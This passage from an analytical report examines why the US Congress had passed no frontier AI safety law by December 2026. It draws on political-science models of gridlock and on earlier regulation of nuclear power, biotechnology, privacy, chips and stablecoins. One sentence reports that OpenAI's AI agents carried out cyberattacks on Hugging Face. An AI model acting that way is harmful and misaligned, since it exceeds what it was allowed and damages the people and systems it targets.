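- the larger of *m* and 2*r* − *q*, if *q* is above *r*
- the smaller of *m* and 2*l* − *q*, if *q* is below *l*

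Suppose *m* is 50 and the existing policy is 80. The formula gives 2 × 67 − 80 = 54. Senator 67 is 13 steps from both 80 and 54, so 54 is the strictest policy that senator will accept. If the existing policy is 95, senator 67 dislikes it so much that the middle senator can get exactly what they want.

Without a filibuster, supporters of laxer rules would need only 51 votes, and senator 50 would cast the deciding one, so the interval would shrink to 50–67.

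| Existing policy | New policy with the filibuster | New policy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 47 | 50 |
| 45 | No change | 50 |
| 60 | No change | No change |
| 80 | 54 | 54 |
| 95 | 50 | 50 |

In this example, ending the filibuster would help only people who want laxer rules, because supporters of stricter rules would still need 67 votes to override a veto if the president opposed them. LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock* notes that a simple majority of senators could end the filibuster. Doing so would make stricter rules easier to pass only under a president willing to sign them.

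Replacing the president can do more to break gridlock than replacing many senators. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare give family leave as an example of a policy that was stuck because the president would veto any change. George H. W. Bush vetoed two family leave bills, and Bill Clinton signed one within weeks of taking office in 1993.

The model also explains why a party that controls the House, Senate and presidency often disappoints its supporters. Binder (2015), in *The Dysfunctional Congress*, cites Clinton's proposed economic stimulus in 1993 and George W. Bush's attempt to privatize part of Social Security in 2005. Both presidents had majorities in Congress, but neither could win over the sixtieth senator.

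The pivotal politics model predicts that Congress will pass fewer important laws when the gridlock interval is wide, but researchers had trouble finding this pattern in statistical tests. Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, suspected that the tests were mixing two kinds of law. The model assumes that senators line up from left to right, but many major laws do not divide them that way. When Gray and Jenkins looked only at laws that did, a wider interval went with fewer laws, as predicted. For other laws, the relationship was reversed. How well the model applies to a new technology therefore depends partly on whether regulating that technology becomes a left–right issue.

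### When the world changes and the law does not

Policy drift occurs when a law stays the same but its effects change because the world has changed. A minimum wage fixed in dollars buys less each year, and a fixed number of inspectors covers a smaller share of a growing industry. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, point out that people who gain from drift only need to block an update, which is much easier in the US system than passing one. Blocking also attracts less attention than repealing a popular law.

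Callander and Krehbiel add drift to the pivotal model by treating a law's effect as its content plus whatever has changed in the world. Suppose Congress set a policy at 60, on a scale where higher numbers are laxer, and a new technology makes it laxer in practice. If its effect moves to 65, it is still inside the gridlock interval and Congress does nothing, even though the effect is now further from what most senators want. If it moves to 80, Congress acts and the result is 54, which is stricter than the original law.

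A technology that no rules cover would start near the lax end, perhaps at 95, so the model predicts that Congress will regulate it substantially. A gridlock interval of 41 to 67 therefore can't explain why a powerful new technology remains almost unregulated.

The lack of a federal law on frontier AI may be partly because many senators want little regulation. Ranking senators from strictest to laxest does not show how strict any of them is, so the 67th senator might be happy with almost no rules. The gridlock interval would then extend to the lax end of the scale. Another possible cause is that party leaders keep bills from reaching a vote.

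Senators may also hesitate to pass a law because it will be hard to change later. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018) models lawmakers who expect further economic and political shocks, and finds that they vote in a more polarized way than their current preferences would suggest. The effect grows as the policy environment becomes more volatile and as the required majority gets larger. A senator who likes a strict rule today might vote against it for fear of being unable to loosen it if the danger turns out to be small. The model implies that fast-moving technology makes agreement harder when laws most need revision.

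Congress can get around this problem by delegating to an agency. Suppose a policy is at 60 and everyone expects technology to shift its effect by 5 steps in an unknown direction. Even if all senators agreed beforehand to correct the law afterward, senator 67 would welcome a shift to 65 and refuse to reverse it, and senator 41 would do the same with a shift to 55. An agency with authority over the policy could make the correction without another vote. The supermajority requirement that keeps Congress from correcting the law would then protect the agency from interference.

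Callander and Krehbiel work out which agencies both sides would trust with this power. If senators' dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their favorite policy, the agency's own favorite policy, *a*, must satisfy:

*r* − √((*r* − *q*)² + *γ*²/2) ≤ *a* ≤ *l* + √((*q* − *l*)² + *γ*²/2)

Here *γ* is the size of the expected shift. With *l* = 41, *r* = 67, *q* = 60 and *γ* = 5, Congress would give full discretion only to an agency whose preferred policy was between about 59.2 and 60.3, which is almost exactly what existing law provides. A larger expected shift widens this range only a little.

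All this assumes that somebody benefits from the drift, but sometimes changes make a policy worse for everyone, which Callander and Martin (2016) call "decay" in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*. When cars spread through American cities in the early twentieth century, thousands of children died in traffic. Everyone could agree that the old traffic laws needed updating, although the new ones favored drivers over pedestrians. In the model, decay can dislodge even a policy in the middle of the gridlock interval, and whoever controls the agenda can use the urgency to get a new policy closer to what they want.

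Callander and Martin find that a sudden crisis produces a quick response, while slow decay can build up if some policymakers notice it before others. Congress's perfect record on the September 11 issues and its quick rescue of the banks in 2008 both fit this prediction. But a shock does not always lead to a law, and Congress could not agree on new gun restrictions after the killing of schoolchildren in Newtown, Connecticut, in 2012.

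### Parties, leaders and committees

Polarization widens the gridlock interval. According to *Legislating in polarized times* (Binder, 2018), the 51st and 60th senators wanted similar things when the parties overlapped, so a majority could usually win the last few votes with a modest amendment. Now the 60th vote often belongs to a member of the other party who wants something quite different.

Binder statistically analyzed the Congresses from 1947 to 2012 and found more deadlock when the parties were further apart and when the House and Senate differed more, even if the same party controlled both. She measured the differences between the chambers by comparing their support for final bills that both had voted on. The average gap ranged from 2 percentage points in 1955–56 to 11 in 1993–94. LegBranch's *Our Very Unproductive Congress* (2013) described the Congress of 2011–12, which had a Republican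 House and a Democratic Senate, as the least productive since the Civil War, but Binder's result holds even when that Congress is excluded. Democrats will control both chambers in 2027, so split control, at least, will not be an obstacle then.

The parties also have less reason to compromise when either could soon win full control. The political scientist Frances Lee, whose work Binder cites, found that since 1980 the majority party's margin in the House and Senate has averaged half of what it was between 1933 and 1980. A party that expects to win the next election may prefer to wait and pass the bill it wants, or to deny its opponents an achievement to campaign on. Congressional votes alone can't show how much polarization comes from this competition for control and how much from disagreement over policy.

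Party leaders can protect even an extreme policy by controlling the agenda. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, whose theory Binder reviews, describe the majority party as a cartel that keeps bills off the floor when most of its members prefer the existing policy. Suppose the majority party consists of senators 50 to 100 and the existing policy is 80. An open vote would replace it with 54, but the party's middle member, senator 75, much prefers 80, so the leaders can simply never schedule the vote. This would explain how a very lax policy survives even when two-thirds of the chamber would accept something stricter.

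Nearly half of the 103 issues in *Collective Representation in Congress* never received a recorded vote in a chamber that had to approve them, usually the Senate. This fits the cartel theory, but leaders may also skip a vote because they expect a filibuster. Gray and Jenkins found that the pivotal model explained the number of ideological laws better than theories of party agenda control did, so the cartel is probably not the main cause of gridlock on ideological issues.

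Committees can also delay a bill, particularly when several have jurisdiction over it and more than one chair can hold it up. But research on gridlock focuses much more on parties and pivots than on jurisdiction, and some of it treats committees as a remedy. Scott Adler and John Wilkerson argue that when laws expire on a schedule, committees have to review them regularly, which leads to more cooperation than the headlines suggest. Binder is skeptical, because Congress often has to accept a short expiry date to renew a law at all. Committees have also lost influence to party leaders. Vanderbilt University's *Legislative gridlock did not stop lawmaking*, which summarizes a report on the Congress of 2023–24, says this loss is continuing and damaging expertise in Congress.

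### How much does Congress still get done?

David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that, since 1946, Congress had passed about as many landmark laws under divided government as under unified government. Mayhew identified these laws using journalists' judgments at the time and policy specialists' later judgments. The finding challenged the assumption that divided government causes gridlock. Public mood and the timing of presidential terms seemed to matter more.

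Howell, Adler and colleagues disputed the result in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, arguing that Mayhew had combined two series of laws that behaved differently over time. They sorted all 17,663 public laws from the period into four levels of significance and found that divided government reduced the number of landmark laws. But the reduction is only a few landmark laws per term, according to research by Benjamin Schneer reported by the Niskanen Center.

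Binder's results also don't rule out Mayhew's view. In her longer series, divided government was associated with more deadlock, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance. The main reason was the Congress of 2003–04, when Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency but left 60 percent of salient issues unresolved, compared with an average of 40 percent under unified government. On this evidence, the return of divided government in January 2027 will probably prevent a few major laws from passing, but many of the obstacles would exist under unified government too.

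Lee goes further than Mayhew, telling Roll Call in 2022 that "Congress is not in gridlock." She thinks journalists and their readers pay attention to close partisan fights and miss the agreements. In the few years before she spoke, Congress had banned surprise medical bills, created a federal cybersecurity agency and replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement. It had also passed a major revision of anti-money-laundering rules as part of a defense bill, where few people noticed it. Lee and Curry argue in *Nonparty Government* that most laws, including major ones, still pass with substantial support from both parties.

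This is good evidence that Congress can legislate, but weaker evidence against gridlock. If most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and neither party has 60 seats, nearly every bill that passes will have bipartisan support, no matter how many issues Congress leaves unresolved. Vanderbilt's findings have a similar limitation. Its researchers identified members of both parties who got bills enacted in 2023–24 despite the House's leadership troubles, but some lawmakers will rank as the most effective in any Congress.

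Lee's point about publicity is harder to dismiss, because Binder's measure includes only issues that the Times discussed in editorials. Quiet successes such as the money-laundering rules may not be counted. But within Binder's data, publicity does not seem to hurt an issue's chances. Congress failed to resolve about 54 percent of the issues that received a single editorial and about 43 percent of those that received five or more. The difference is within the margin of error, but Binder suspects that many of the less prominent issues failed because hardly anyone in Congress cared about them.

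## Has gridlock stopped the United States from governing earlier technologies?

Congress passed a law on atomic energy within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima. It has never passed a general consumer privacy law, although the Federal Trade Commission asked for an online privacy law in 2000. Gridlock does not affect every new technology equally, and comparing cases with such different outcomes can suggest why.

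### Nuclear energy

The public learned of the atomic bomb in August 1945. The Army backed the first bill to control the technology, the May-Johnson bill. A new movement of scientists helped defeat it by arguing that it gave the military too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. President Truman dropped his support for the bill, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill for civilian control. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb program, the Senate passed McMahon's bill on June 1, 1946, the House followed on July 20, and Truman signed it on August 1.

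The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), made the AEC the owner of all fissionable material in the country, and left no room for a private nuclear industry. Congress acknowledged in the Act's first section that the effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined" and that any legislation on it would "necessarily be subject to revision".

Congress made a major revision eight years later. Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that officials feared Britain and the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power. One AEC commissioner, Thomas Murray, warned in 1953 that countries short of energy might drift toward the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race". Companies told Congress that they could make no progress without secret technical data. The Atomic Energy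 Act of 1954 gave them access to it and let them build reactors under license. It also required the AEC to protect the public from radiation while promoting the industry and making weapons.

Those duties soon conflicted. In 1956 the AEC's outside safety advisers reported they had too little information to be sure a reactor planned within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo would be safe. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House committee that he would attend the groundbreaking, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. In August the AEC granted a conditional permit by a vote of three to one.

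Senator Clinton Anderson responded by proposing to establish the safety advisers in law, publish their reports and require a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three proposals, but Anderson attached them to a bill that the AEC and the industry badly wanted. The bill added $500 million of government insurance to the $60 million per reactor that private insurers offered. General Electric had threatened to stop work on a plant if Congress did not provide insurance. The AEC accepted Anderson's amendments to avoid endangering the bill, which passed in August 1957.

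Anderson's staff had also considered giving safety regulation to a separate agency, but advised against it because qualified regulators would be hard to recruit. Congress did not create such an agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), until 1974. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold in the 1960s while its staff grew by half. The average wait for a construction license rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970.

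### Biotechnology

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. They debated the dangers at a February 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines for the research it funded. According to a timeline in North Dakota State University's *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, a federal law then seemed imminent, but by mid-1978 Congress had given up on passing one.

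Senator Edward Kennedy's bill to create a commission on such research passed the Senate in May 1976 but died in the House, according to *Germ-Line Gene Editing*. Later bills would have extended safety rules to laboratories that the NIH did not fund. Their supporters generally agreed on using the NIH guidelines as the standard but disagreed on whether cities and states could set stricter rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that the House bill had a strong clause overriding local rules, while Kennedy's Senate bill did not.

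The Reagan administration chose to regulate biotechnology under existing laws. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) assigned each product to an agency according to its use. The Food and Drug Administration reviewed engineered foods and drugs, the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed microbial pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture reviewed plants and animals. Where several agencies had authority, one usually took the lead. The White House argued that existing laws would protect the public sooner than a new one could and give companies more certainty. It also doubted that a single law could cover such varied products.

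Fogelman writes in the journal *Environmental Law* that a committee of 18 agencies had found the old statutes inadequate for regulating biotechnology research. The Federal Plant Pest Act, for example, applied only to organisms that harmed plants.

Forty years later, the framework is still in place. Federal officials have updated it twice, but according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Revisiting the U.S. Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology*, calls for deeper changes have gone largely unanswered. The Department of Agriculture modernized its rule on engineered crops in 2020, after what the American Society of Plant Biologists' *Policy Update* describes as more than fifteen years of proposals and discussions. A federal court in California struck down the new rule on December 2, 2024, after developers had taken more than 200 crops through the new process.

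### Online platforms and privacy

In 1995, as the internet was reaching the general public, a New York court ruled that an online service could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because the service moderated its message boards. Congress overrode this ruling the next year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which says that websites are generally not liable for what their users post and can remove objectionable material in good faith without losing that protection. The law cost the government nothing and removed a serious legal risk for a young industry. Congress narrowed the protection in 2018 to address sex trafficking.

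A privacy law would mostly limit what companies can do with people's data. Citizens Against Government Waste's *House of Representatives Considers Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation* (2026) notes that the previous three Congresses had failed to pass such a law. In April 2026, House Republicans tried again with the SECURE Data Act, which would replace state privacy laws with a national standard. By late July the bill was stuck in committee with no timetable, and *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reported that neither party in the Senate was treating privacy as an immediate priority.

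Delay has probably made a federal privacy law harder to pass. The law firm Wiley's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) counts 21 comprehensive state privacy laws. Companies that must follow them all have good reason to want a single federal law, but members of Congress from states with strong laws would be voting to weaken their own constituents' protections.

Legislation on children's online safety has stalled because the House and Senate disagree, not because of the filibuster. In 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, well above the 60 needed to end a filibuster, as part of a larger bill that died in the House. In June 2026 the House advanced its own package, but it lacked the Senate's support, largely because it left out a "duty of care", a legal duty on platforms to take reasonable steps to protect children from certain harms. Binder also found that disagreement between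 the chambers is associated with deadlock.

### Semiconductors and stablecoins

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52 billion in subsidies and additional tax credits for the American semiconductor industry. *Long-Awaited ‘CHIPS and Science Act’ Headed to Biden Following Congressional Drama* (Thomas, 2022) traces the act to a bipartisan bill from June 2020. A version became law within months as part of the annual defense bill, but without funding. Support for funding grew in early 2021, when the pandemic disrupted chip supplies.

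Many Republicans had long opposed subsidizing industry. Those who changed their minds worried that chip production was concentrated in Asia, and some saw a chance to attract investment to states such as Texas and Ohio. Congress still didn't approve the subsidies until July 2022, largely because the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, attached them to a much broader bill on competition with China. The House and Senate wrote different versions of that bill, and some of the worst disputes were over trade and foreign relations provisions. Then the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, held up the bill to discourage Democrats from passing a separate climate and health package through reconciliation.

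The deadlock broke when Senator Joe Manchin appeared to abandon that package. Negotiators dropped many disputed provisions, and the Senate passed the rest 64 to 33. Seventeen Republicans voted in favor (EY, *Senate passes $280 billion 'Chips-Plus' bill*, 2022). Hours later, Manchin and Schumer announced a new deal on the climate package. In response, House Republican leaders urged their members to vote against the chips bill, but it passed with 24 Republican votes.

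Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. They became a political issue in 2019, when Facebook announced plans for a digital currency called Libra. A large stablecoin, TerraUSD, collapsed in May 2022, but Congress did not pass a law then. The GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, came three years later and moved quickly. According to Latham & Watkins' *The GENIUS Act of 2025* (2025), the bill was introduced in the Senate on February 4, 2025. The Senate passed it 68 to 30 on June 17, the House passed it 308 to 122 on July 17, and the president signed it the next day.

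The GENIUS Act's main rules require stablecoin issuers to back their coins fully with dollars or similar assets, and require annual audits for issuers with more than $50 billion in coins, according to The Block's *Trump signs stablecoin GENIUS Act* (2025). These are real restrictions, but the industry had lobbied for legislation for years because clear rules would help stablecoins become an ordinary means of payment. Nearly half of House Democrats voted for the bill, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump signs stablecoin law as crypto industry aims for mainstream adoption* (2025).

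### What broke the deadlock?

The table lists the 1946 and 1954 nuclear laws separately because their aims differed so much. Several entries are matters of judgment.

| Case | From public issue to law | Crisis | Foreign rivalry | Industry support | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy, 1946 | 1 year | Yes | Emerging | Almost no industry yet | Restrained |
| Nuclear energy, 1954 | 8 years after the first law | No | Strong | Yes | Enabled |
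| Biotechnology | No new general statute | No | Recent | Mixed | Old laws applied |
| Section 230, 1996 | About 1 year after the court ruling | No | No | Yes | Enabled |
| Consumer privacy | No general law since 2000 | No | Weak | Depends on the terms | Would restrain |
| Semiconductors, 2022 | 2 years | Chip shortage | Strong | Yes | Spent money |
| Stablecoins, 2025 | 6 years | In 2022 | Weak | Yes | Enabled, with limits |

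Crises helped Congress pass laws in 1946 and 2022, but it passed the other three without an immediate crisis, and the TerraUSD collapse did not produce a law by itself. Foreign rivalry gave Republicans a reason to accept chip subsidies, but it has done less for biotechnology so far. A national commission began urging Congress to simplify the biotechnology rules in April 2025 and was still doing so in January 2026. Bergeson and Hutton (2026) report in *NSCEB Paper Outlines Policy Options to Modernize Oversight of Biotechnology Products* the commission's warning that developers can move faster in China.

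Industry support best fits the pattern of which laws passed. Every law in the table after 1946 had the backing of the industry it affected and gave that industry something valuable, such as money, legal certainty or permission to operate. Restraints could pass as part of such a bargain, as Anderson's safety reforms did in 1957 and the stablecoin audit requirements did in 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn tried a similar trade in 2026 by combining the Kids Online Safety Act with the override of state AI laws that the Trump administration wanted. By July 21 she had not secured the president's final endorsement.

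Congress can also pass restraints without such a bargain. *Germ-Line Editing and Congressional Reaction* (2017) describes a provision in an annual spending bill, which President Obama signed in December 2015, that blocked treatments that would alter the DNA people pass on to their children. As in 1946, there was hardly any industry to object. The ban on surprise medical bills fits this pattern less well, because it restrained established businesses.

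Even if the pattern is real, these seven cases can't show what causes it. An enabling law might pass because companies lobby for it or because few people stand to lose from it, and in these cases the two usually occur together. Even if the table's four explanatory factors had only two possible values each, they would form 16 combinations, and seven cases can cover fewer than half. The 1946 and 2022 Congresses also differed in many other ways, including how polarized they were.

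The choice of cases is another problem. In a RAND study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) picked nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already citing them as models for AI, and found none of them a perfect analogue. The cases here are also well known and were chosen for their different outcomes, so they can show that Congress sometimes acts quickly, but not how often it does.

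### No law, or a law that is hard to revise

"Gridlock" can refer to two different failures. One is the lack of a general federal law, as in consumer privacy. The other is a failure to update existing laws, which is close to policy drift. Biotechnology has plenty of laws, but the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026) recommends that Congress change them because agencies are reviewing new products under statutes written for older ones.

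Nuclear law has been easier to revise, though the revisions have often been slow. The conflict between the AEC's duties was obvious by 1956, but Congress took another 18 years to separate them. It amended the law again in 2019 and 2024. The NRC has also made large changes under its existing powers. It tightened its oversight after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and in 2000, under pressure from Congress and the industry, it adopted a more flexible system that concentrated on the most serious risks. Longstreth and colleagues warn that repeated reform has drawbacks, because agency staff and companies can need years to learn a new system. They count more than 25 rulemakings under way because of a 2025 executive order, while the NRC is still carrying out the 2019 and 2024 laws.

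Laws that spend money are easier to revise. In July 2025, Republicans raised the CHIPS Act's tax credit from 25 to 35 percent through reconciliation. A month later, the Trump administration converted grants to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10 percent in the company, without asking Congress for a new law. The stablecoin rules would be harder to change, since the Byrd rule would probably keep most of them out of a reconciliation bill. They take effect by January 2027, so it is too early to know how well they will last.

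The Department of Agriculture had the power to revise its rules on engineered crops, which is the usual remedy for an outdated law, but it took more than fifteen years to use that power. A judge threw out the revised rules four years later. In June 2025, the department amended its regulations to reflect the ruling, the National Law Review reported.

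## Why has Congress not passed a law on frontier AI?

By December 5, 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring developers of frontier AI to test their models, report accidents or publish safety plans, though it had passed narrower measures. The Take It Down Act, which the House approved 409 to 2 and President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed it in December 2025 as the only AI bill enacted. According to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the annual defense bill also included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

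The best-known AI proposal to fail in Congress was an attempt to stop regulation. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their reconciliation bill. Senators rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money to get it past the Byrd rule. A deal to save it collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported a second attempt that November. Party leaders left the preemption language out of the defense bill, and Trump signed the December executive order against state AI laws.

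That order also told White House advisers to draft a legislative proposal that would override conflicting state laws. The White House released a National Policy Framework with seven "pillars" in March 2026, according to *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*. Nine months later, Congress had not turned it into law.

### A study of 150 bills

Khan, Rushdi and Akengin tried to find out where AI bills get stuck. Their *From Proposals to Enactment*, a poster for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, covers 150 bills from 2017 to August 2025. Three passed, none of them on AI safety, and 89 stalled in committee. The poster defines an "action rate" as:

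action rate = (bills passed + bills declined) / bills proposed

The poster gives this rate as 4.23 percent for AI bills and 6.25 percent for all bills. But with 3 bills passed and 1 declined, the AI rate should be 4 out of 150, or 2.7 percent. With 150 bills or fewer, the only fractions that round to 4.23 percent are 3 out of 71 and 6 out of 142, and neither appears on the poster. The poster's categories also add up to 146 bills, not 150: 26 with no action, 89 stalled in committee, 13 left on a calendar, 14 expired and 4 finished. The total reaches 150 only if the 4 finished bills are counted twice.

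Correcting the rate makes AI bills look worse. At the rate for all bills, about nine of the 150 would have finished, rather than four. However, the Congress that began in 2025 had 16 months left when the data end, so its bills still had time to finish. The data set also can't include every AI bill. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* cites a Brennan Center count of more than 150 in the Congress of 2023–24 alone, none of which became law.

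Khan and colleagues also report that bills with more sponsors are more likely to stall, perhaps because broad coalitions prolong debate. The evidence for this is weak. They tested 12 features of bills, and only the number of sponsors had a low p-value, 0.027. They say they applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests, but the p-values they print look uncorrected. Corrected values can't exceed 1, and with this many unimportant features most would be exactly 1, but none of the printed values is. If 0.027 is uncorrected, it misses the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.0042, which is the usual 0.05 divided by 12. Even if none of the features mattered, at least one of 12 independent tests would reach 0.027 about 28 percent of the time.

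The result also depends on what "stalling" means. If it means failing to reach a final outcome, only four bills did not stall, far too few for the model to estimate the effects of 12 features. If it means getting stuck in committee, the 26 bills that got no action count as not stalling. A bill with one sponsor that everyone ignored would then look better than a popular bill that got partway. That alone could produce the result. Under either definition, the result gives sponsors no reason to stop looking for cosponsors.

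### The bills of 2026

The politics changed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the shift was most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and trying to override state safety laws.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require the largest developers to undergo an audit twice a year and bar states from regulating AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety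 group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill limited to frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with additional duties for bigger companies:

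- Every such developer would publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo an annual audit.
- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

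The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, roughly a risk of contributing to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

Outside checks under the FRONTIER Act could take about 18 months to begin. The bill would give a new Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the biggest companies would then have up to a year after the first license to hire a checker (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Officials might want that power if developers keep finding ways to improve models without more training.

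The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new requirements on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The bill's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the kind it targeted. The bill would have left some other state laws in place, including those that protect minors. The summary does not mention a three-year limit, although Roll Call was still describing one in September.

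Pressure grew over the summer, when OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill and was pushing for a committee markup in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On September 16, ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to their leaders urging them to act immediately and noting that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

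Senators had too many proposals and had not agreed on any of them. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report of a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) also covered Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, and found no timetable for a vote on any of the proposals. John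 Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told reporters that no solution had reached "the point that it's going to have a vote", according to *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026).

The proposals became stronger after the November elections. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main ones as they stood on December 4:

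| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main controls | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards and developer liability |
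| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors first released it as an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would let the department's AI testing center limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, so the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

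The biggest change in Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act is that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

### Would a simple majority have been enough?

The standard explanation for inaction, the Senate's 60-vote threshold, fits this record badly. No frontier AI bill had reached a Senate floor vote by the time the talks stalled in September. House leaders had not brought one to a vote either, although the House has no filibuster. The ban on state AI laws needed only a simple majority because it was part of a reconciliation bill, and it lost by 98 votes. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed, but the ban would have survived if it had had 51 firm supporters.

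The 60-vote threshold still influences what senators negotiate. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025 and 2026, so an ordinary bill needed at least seven votes from the other side. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in September that the question was whether "we get bipartisan agreement". If a simple majority had been enough, Republicans could have tried to pass a light federal standard that replaced state laws, and would have had less reason to offer Democrats testing or a power to block models. The filibuster may therefore help explain why Congress has not overridden the states, but it does much less to explain the lack of a safety law.

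The committee system may be another reason. Khan and colleagues recommend special AI committees so that chairs can't block bills by ignoring them. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and LegiScan showed no action by either as of early September. Rival bills would also put different departments in charge, which affects which committees oversee the work. Trahan chose Commerce, Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, and a "kill switch" bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give new powers to Homeland Security.

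These disputes probably caused some delay. But the 11 bills that cleared House committees over the summer then waited for a floor vote, and with faster committee work the FRONTIER Act would probably have become the twelfth bill waiting. Committee chairs often shelve bills that party leaders don't want, so the large number of bills that stall in committee doesn't show that committees are the cause.

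### Preemption as the price of a law

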